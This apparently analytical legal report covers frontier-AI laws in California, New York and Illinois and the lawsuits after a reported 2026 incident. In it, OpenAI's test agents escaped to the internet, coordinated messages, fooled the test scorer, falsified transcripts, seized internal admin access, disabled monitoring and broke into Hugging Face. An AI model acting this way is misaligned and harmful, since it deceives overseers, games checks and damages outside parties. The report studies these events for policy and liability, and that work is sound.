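SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the European rules could cover some models that California's do not. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, whether or not it plans to release it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

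Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets someone outside the company run it, change it, copy it or build it into another program. Sharing it with an outside firm mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A company that gives a new agent to all its own engineers has therefore not deployed it and does not have to publish a report.

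California's statute requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the developer's oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased models' weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects the clause on oversight to growing concern that advanced systems may evade the controls on them. The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

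Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

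SB 53's revenue test could exempt a company that never sells its models from writing a framework or sending summaries. Only large developers have these duties, and such a company may have too little revenue to qualify as one, however much its investors have given it. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position if its models are big enough for the law to cover. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so, because the fines apply only to large developers.

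### When is internal use "extensive"?

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the term could refer to how long or how much a company uses a model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results.

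These measures can give different results. OpenAI let only a small number of staff use the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, but it ran tens of thousands of agents in the tests that resulted in the attack. Such use could be small when measured by the number of employees but very large when measured by computing power.

The framework only has to describe the company's own approach, so in practice the company can write the definition itself. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wider internal use is one way to do such a check. Once a company publishes its approach, it must follow it or risk a fine, which gives a cautious lawyer some reason to keep the definition vague.

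Kwon and Casper consider the meaning of "extensively" the most important ambiguity in the state laws. It matters less for the rest of SB 53, because the word appears only in the clause on reviews. The framework must address catastrophic risk from any internal use, and the duty to send summaries does not depend on how many people use a model or how often.

### The confidential summaries

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing.

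According to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, legislators responded to opponents by removing internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The summaries are now exempt from California's public records law, and only officials who need to know what they contain may read them. The office must produce an annual report from January 2027, but that report covers critical safety incidents, in anonymised form, and need not mention the summaries. The legislature's reason for the secrecy was that publishing such information could threaten public safety. This is sensible for a description of how an agent defeated a company's monitoring, but less so for a statement that a company uses three unreleased models daily.

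SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain or give the office a right to see the assessment behind it. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials have to accept the company's description and have no technical means of checking it. A company could also make many small changes to a model between summaries without disclosing any of them, as it could under the EU's Code of Practice.

Because of this secrecy, the public has to rely mainly on the companies for evidence about internal-use assessments, as with Anthropic's redacted risk report. If California officials received only a short summary of such an assessment, they might not learn of doubts like those METR raised about Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

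### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a critical safety incident?

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The July 2026 intrusion is a good test of these definitions, assuming OpenAI's prototype was large enough to be a frontier model.

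- **Model weights:** Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. There is no sign that the agents took any weights, and nobody was hurt.
- **Catastrophic harm:** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But there is no evidence of losses anywhere near $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that any harm is enough once the feared kind of event has happened, but this is a stretch, because the scale of the damage is part of what makes a risk catastrophic.
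- **Loss of control:** A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but again there were no injuries.
- **Deception:** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not require any injury, but there is an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

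Only the definition based on deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but the exception depends on the evaluation's purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability, not to learn whether they would deceive their developer. The exception therefore probably does not cover what the agents did, although OpenAI could argue that a test of hacking ability is bound to elicit attempts to defeat controls.

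It is harder to show that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by deceiving it. They wanted to fool the test's scorer, and agents falsified parts of some transcripts. However, escaping onto the internet and leaving messages on an internal service was disobedient but not obviously deceptive, and some staff had seen the messages. OpenAI might also deny that the scorer was a "control". It would have more trouble denying that the episode showed an increased risk, since hundreds of agents had cooperated to attack another company's servers.

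The definition might therefore cover the intrusion, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it does not. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover it and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. The gap was partly deliberate, because the changes listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm.

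Even if the intrusion qualified, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. On 5 July staff learned that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that was already a critical safety incident, the 15 days ended on 20 July, a week after the agents' last activity at Hugging Face. New York's law, which was not yet in force, allows only 72 hours, so a report under it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

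California's attorney general might find it easier to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework, which must cover how the company responds to incidents and manages the risk of models circumventing oversight. If OpenAI had promised steps that its staff did not take in May or June, the state could seek a penalty without proving that any of the four definitions applied. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

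### What employees can report

SB 53 does not provide for inspections or audits. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reporters and customers see little of an internal model, so the state would depend even more on employees to report problems with it.

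SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

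At OpenAI in July, the staff who responded to security alerts would probably have qualified for the bill's protections, but an engineer who happened to notice agents leaving each other messages might not have. Engineers outside the covered group can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute, but a dangerous internal model may not violate any law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the considerable protection that qualifying employees have, but there may be few such employees.

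### Changes since the intrusion

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company had opposed the law before it passed. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced the next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would be a large change, because SB 53 lets companies decide for themselves what level of safety is sufficient.

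The most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies then check those claims. According to the report, California still has to work out which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

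California has so far relied more on trusting companies than on checking what they do. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to automated AI research that no longer needs people. All three are especially relevant to internal use. The contributors to their report know the subject from several sides, and some have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI. Their experience makes them well informed, but readers may want to consider these ties when judging how far they trust companies.

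SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. If a company releases nothing, outsiders cannot easily see its revenue or how much computation it uses for training.

### New York and Illinois

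New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They also greatly reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both states copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so applying their laws to the Hugging Face intrusion would raise the same difficulty.

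| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
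| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Registration partly solves the problem of regulators not knowing which companies to regulate. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if it does not. "Develops" and "operates" include internal work. But a company has to list its owners, offices and contacts, not its models, so officials could know about a developer without knowing which models it is running.

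New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that kept an unreleased model on computers in California for staff in California could therefore fall outside it. For the models it covers, the act gives officials more freedom than SB 53 does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. It can also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas the equivalent clauses in the California and Illinois laws mention incident reports but not the summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

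Illinois has the strictest verification requirements. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days.

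An auditor could thus examine how a company manages a model that nobody outside the company knows about. But the audit tests whether the company followed a framework it wrote itself, so a weak policy that staff follow perfectly would pass. The audit also does not directly cover the separate section on incident reports. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is "deployed", plus five years, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of released models. If a company has never supplied a model to a third party, it is unclear when that period would begin or end.

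California's SB 53 already requires nearly the same anonymous reporting channel as the Illinois act, with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, presents the Illinois channel as an advance. California also helps employees in court in ways the Illinois act does not, including by placing a strict burden of proof on the company. New York's lack of whistleblower provisions matters more than these differences, especially because the state does not require audits either.

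### The federal bill and pre-emption

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give officials much better access to information than any of the state laws, but it has a gap for internal models. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. According to Kwon and Casper, the bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The department could request code, training data and model weights, and would examine dangers such as scheming and loss of control.

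The bill would prohibit a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it had met these obligations, but it defines "deploy" as releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company that ignored a request for its model's weights and used the model only for its own research would arguably break the duty to cooperate, but the ban would not stop it from using the model. Kwon and Casper add that the department could not request anything from a company it did not know about. A company could run a powerful internal model for years before a whistleblower or a release revealed it.

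The simplest fix would be to extend the ban to internal use. But that would require a clear starting point, and Kwon and Casper think internal models often lack one. It could also stop a company from running the experiments it needs to evaluate a model. A narrower rule might prohibit internal use only after a developer had refused a specific request from the department.

Federal law can also override, or pre-empt, state law. SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for secret government work on an unreleased model. All three states also let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

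Congress has been slower than the states. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California's experience could inform federal policy. The federal government has also pressured states that regulate AI, and IAPP mentions Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Such measures may discourage a state from passing or enforcing a law, but the duties that state laws impose on internal use remain in force unless Congress overrides them, a court strikes them down or the state itself withdraws them.

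## Who is liable when an internal system harms an outsider?

In autumn 2026 a legal nonprofit, and then the state of California, sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face. Both relied mainly on general laws about hacking, unfair business practices and public nuisance. These laws apply whether or not a company sells the system that caused the harm, so OpenAI can't avoid them by arguing that its prototype was never a product. The plaintiffs face other problems, especially proving what anyone at OpenAI knew.

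### The two California lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can rely on a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice, and LASST chose the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

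LASST sued OpenAI because Hugging Face had not. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" but thought it had "structural reasons" for not acting. One reason may be that OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI bodies in the same court on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

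OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

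California's Attorney General based the state's case on the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, rather than on SB 53. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only those two provisions. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state's main accusations don't depend on one. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies. Under SB 53, the question would be whether OpenAI had followed its published framework. Here, the state uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's assurances about strict control and constant oversight were misleading.

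There are good reasons to prefer the older laws to SB 53. SB 53's fines can't force a company to change its methods, and its definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the intrusion. Under the older laws, a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $2,500 for each. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated at $1,250 per violation.

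### Who knew about the break-in?

LASST's hacking claim has three main elements. OpenAI must have accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone or something to access them, it must have lacked permission, and it must have acted knowingly.

Access and lack of permission are both easy to show. OpenAI launched the agents, and they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some agents used genuine credentials, but finding a leaked password doesn't give someone permission to enter. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", a term that covers viruses and similar code. Those claims require knowledge too.

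Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST's complaint attributes that knowledge to the agents themselves, accusing them of "knowingly" entering the system. The complaint also accuses employees or officers of causing the entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The law does not treat software as an employee with a mind of its own, even though some of the agents described the attack in their written reasoning as unethical and outside their task. If an employee had written that while hacking a rival for the company's benefit, a court might well have attributed the employee's knowledge to the company.

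Courts that have dealt with automated decisions have looked for a person whose knowledge and intentions they could examine. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the program's author had known and intended. That approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. OpenAI's engineers did not write a rule telling agents to attack Hugging Face, so examining their intentions would probably help OpenAI's defense.

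Employees' knowledge is a more conventional basis for the claim. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents "were running amok" before the attack, in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Staff had seen forbidden internet use in May and had learned by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. The company restarted the tests two days later.

A company can know that its agents are misbehaving without knowing that they will enter a particular company's computers, or any outsider's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures, whose software gathered information from Facebook accounts, had knowingly violated the same California law. But people at Power Ventures had chosen the target, and Facebook had written to tell them to stop. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face or to have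 been aware of the break-in while it was happening.

Wilful blindness could fill some of this gap. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. If a California court used this test, LASST would need something like an email in which a manager suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and told staff not to look. Leaders who had not heard about the agents' messages would not be wilfully blind for that reason alone.

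### What section 1714.46 does

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (enacted by AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies heavily on this law, because OpenAI's natural reply would otherwise be that the agents acted by themselves.

Section 1714.46 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted of its own accord, but plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims. Likewise, if another law punishes only those who "knowingly" cause harm, a prosecutor still has to prove what the defendant knew. OpenAI can therefore accept full responsibility for launching the agents and still deny that anyone knew they would break into Hugging Face. Section 1714.46 also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

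LASST could argue that this makes the section nearly useless, since a company could defeat any hacking claim by letting agents choose their own targets. That is a weakness in the hacking law, but the section is still useful in other kinds of cases. In a negligence case, for instance, it would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents' decisions were an independent cause that broke the link between its carelessness and the damage.

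The order LASST wants has the same problem. One of its terms would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through agents. If OpenAI did not act knowingly in July, it could repeat the episode without violating that term. An order that required specific precautions, such as monitoring agents' reasoning during every hacking test, would be easier to enforce.

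### A plaintiff that nobody hacked

Under the anti-hacking law, only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can bring a civil claim. Hugging Face could do so, but LASST can't, so LASST used the Unfair Competition Law instead. But since 2004, that law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion.

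California case law gives this some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let an association of doctors sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The time counted only if it went towards protecting the association's mission and not towards preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably answthat LASST exists to explain AI incidents to regulators, so the intrusion created no extra work for it. LASST's best reply is that it had planned to spend the time on something else. Federal courts are stricter about groups that base their right to sue on resources they chose to spend responding to a defendant's conduct, which is one advantage of suing in a state court.

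Section 1714.46 applies when someone alleges that AI harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not LASST's. For the section to apply, a judge would have to accept LASST's lost staff time as harm that the AI caused.

The attorney general doesn't have this problem, since the law authorises him to sue without any loss of his own. The knowledge requirement is also easier to meet in the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The state did not have to show that they knew which children it would poison. If a court applied this reasoning to AI testing, OpenAI's knowledge that its models could attack computers might be enough, even if nobody expected an attack on Hugging Face. However, paint in thousands of homes is a more familiar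 kind of nuisance than a test in a data centre, and the state would have to show that the danger to the public was substantial and unreasonable.

### What the warnings made foreseeable

Negligence may suit Hugging Face's situation better than the hacking law does, although neither California lawsuit is a negligence claim. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused it damage. It would have to show that a careful company would have foreseen that kind of harm, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

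California considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The agents' first note in May was little basis by itself for predicting an attack. But by 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, staff knew that agents had both reached the internet and taken over an internal service.

OpenAI could argue that it had fixed the weakness it knew about, and that nobody had predicted hundreds of agents would cooperate. The first argument has some force, but the second is weaker because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and do not require the defendant to have predicted every step.

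American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. In a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a defendant is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. Extending this to the hacking tests would presumably have cost little compared with a break-in, so *B* was probably small. California doesn't let plaintiffs use improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, but this monitoring existed beforehand.

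Pusateri's remark about every major laboratory would not be a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless.

Damage may be the harder element to prove. California limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the gas had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its servers, which it then had to rebuild. A customer who spent a weekend replacing access tokens would have a weaker claim.

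### Liability without carelessness

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. To decide whether an activity qualifies, American courts now consider factors including how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is and what value it has to the community.

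Running a frontier model with its hacking filters off shares some features with activities that carry strict liability, since few companies do it and a failure could be very serious. But courts are reluctant to impose strict liability where care would have prevented the harm. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to impose it for a chemical leak from a railway tank car because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak.

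The state's complaint doesn't fit this theory well. It alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better sandboxes and oversight, and if that is true, negligence already covers the problem. A third lawsuit fits the theory better. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST's lawyers are among those representing the nonprofits. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers have no reliable method of controlling their systems. If the plaintiffs could prove that, reasonable care could not remove the risk, and the comparison with explosives would be much closer. OpenAI's evidence that standard instructions and monitoring greatly reduce such behaviour weighs against that allegation.

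### A product that leaves against its maker's will

In America, strict liability for defective products normally requires someone to have put the product into commerce. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes negligence and strict liability claims, but it concerns ChatGPT, which the public uses (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Internal use is easy to mistake for release. In its press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had never released the model, so a product claim over it could fail.

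Europe's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to the incidents of that summer. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first commercial use in the EU if it has not already been placed on the market, which could include a company's own use.

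The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar exemption under the previous directive in *Veedfald* (2001). It said the exemption mainly covered cases where someone other than the producer had removed a product from the manufacturing process, but also uses against the producer's wishes, such as before the product was finished. On that reasoning, a developer would have a good defence if a thief stole an unfinished model and used it to hurt people. An agent that escapes from a test by itself is harder to classify because nobody removed it, but it is also an unfinished product acting against its developer's wishes.

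The hospital in *Veedfald* nevertheless lost. Its pharmacy had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and the fluid ruined one before a transplant. Using the fluid to treat a patient was enough to make the hospital liable, even though the fluid had never left its control. It could therefore be easier to hold a company liable for a finished model it deliberately uses in its business than for a prototype that escapes. The new directive uses different wording, so the court would have to decide whether to keep this approach.

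Hugging Face would receive no compensation either way, because the directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers only injuries, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, so copying someone's files would not count.

### The same model with no way out

If an OpenAI engineer had closed the last route to the internet on 10 July, the agents would still have shared messages, collected Hugging Face credentials and planned the attack, but every attempt to connect would have failed. Parts of this scenario did happen. The state's complaint describes agents gaining administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. According to Stanciuc, these included the system that stores the company's passwords and keys. In October OpenAI also reported that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

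| Claim | With the break-in | If every attempt to get out fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | Access is clear; knowledge is in dispute | Fails, because the agents entered only OpenAI's computers |
| Unfair practice, brought by a private group | Arguable | Weak, unless the group learned of the danger and lost money or property because of it |
| Misleading the public, brought by the state | Arguable | Survives if OpenAI's assurances were misleading |
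| Public nuisance | Largely untested for AI | Possible if the court finds that the testing itself endangers the public |
| Negligence | Strong on foreseeability, less certain on recoverable loss | Fails without damage |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Doubtful | Fails without damage |
| EU product liability | Does not compensate Hugging Face | Fails without damage |

The deception claim is the strongest because it concerns what OpenAI told people. If the company promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading whether or not an agent escaped. But liability then depends on what a developer has said publicly, so one that ran the same test without promising anything would be safe from the claim.

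Nuisance law comes closest to covering the dangerous conduct itself. Courts have long been willing to treat gunpowder stored among houses as a nuisance before it explodes. The state objects to unsafe testing in general, not only to one attack, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge would want to know how many of those episodes could have hurt anyone. The four nonprofits go further and challenge frontier development itself, but they too must identify an unlawful or unfair practice and show their own loss.

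### Should a near miss carry a penalty?

The engineer who closed the route in this example did not make OpenAI more careful on 7 July. The company took the same risk in both versions but was lucky in one. Under many laws, such luck makes no difference. For example, drunk driving is an offence even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone.

Compensation after an accident is also a poor deterrent if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that one escape attempt in 1,000 succeeds and causes $500 billion of damage. The average damage is then $500 million per attempt. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion would expect to pay only $100 million per attempt, so it would have too little reason to prevent escape attempts. A fine of about $400 million for each failed attempt would make up the difference. Insurance may not solve this. According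 to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

No regulator could calculate such a fine with confidence, because nobody knows the real probability. A more practical objection is that heavy penalties would discourage companies from looking for problems. Hacking tests are one of the main ways to find out what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, discovered its intrusions by searching its past test runs. If each one had brought a large fine, its lawyers might have advised a smaller search.

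The state's lawsuit already gives companies some reason to think this way. In it, the state uses OpenAI's admission about the 80 losses of control against the company, and also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

American aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names from the reports and does not enforce aviation rules. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator usually does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

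A similar rule for AI developers could excuse a near miss that the company promptly reported and investigated, and penalise one that it hid or ignored. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to report the forbidden internet use in late May, and would have risked a penalty by restarting the tests in July before finding out how the agents were working together. The rule would largely answer the worry about disclosure, although some companies might still avoid tests that could reveal something they would have to report.

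Such a rule works less well when nobody notices the near miss. A pilot usually knows when they have flown at the wrong altitude, but OpenAI's leaders did not know that the agents were communicating. A company that monitored nothing would have nothing to report and would face no penalty, so the law would also have to require it to monitor its agents.

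## How can outsiders oversee a system they cannot see?

A rule that spares a company punishment for a near miss it reports works only if someone can tell when the company has failed to report one. In some other dangerous industries, officials don't have to wait for the company to report a problem. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins. Officials therefore see the work while its risks are least understood. With an internal AI model, they may know only what the company chooses to tell them.

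### Finding out whom to ask

A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under its authority, then demands records, checks them and punishes violations. For internal models, the first step can fail because only the company knows the facts that determine whether the law covers it. Suppose an official hears that a firm has trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, twice California's threshold. The firm replies that the training stayed below the threshold, so the law does not apply. The official needs the training records to check this, but may have no power to demand them until the firm is shown to be covered.

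Products on sale rarely cause this problem. Customers complain about them, researchers test them, and an official can simply buy a subscription.

New York and Illinois partly address the problem by requiring large developers to register. A legislature could also choose a threshold that is easier to observe from outside. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint for a federal law, would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and investors all know something about such spending, so officials could ask them. The test would also cover a well-funded company that sells nothing, which California's revenue test could miss. It would also help to give officials a narrow power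 to ask any company whether it meets the threshold, with a penalty for lying. The company would not have to hand over anything about its models.

### Sixty small changes

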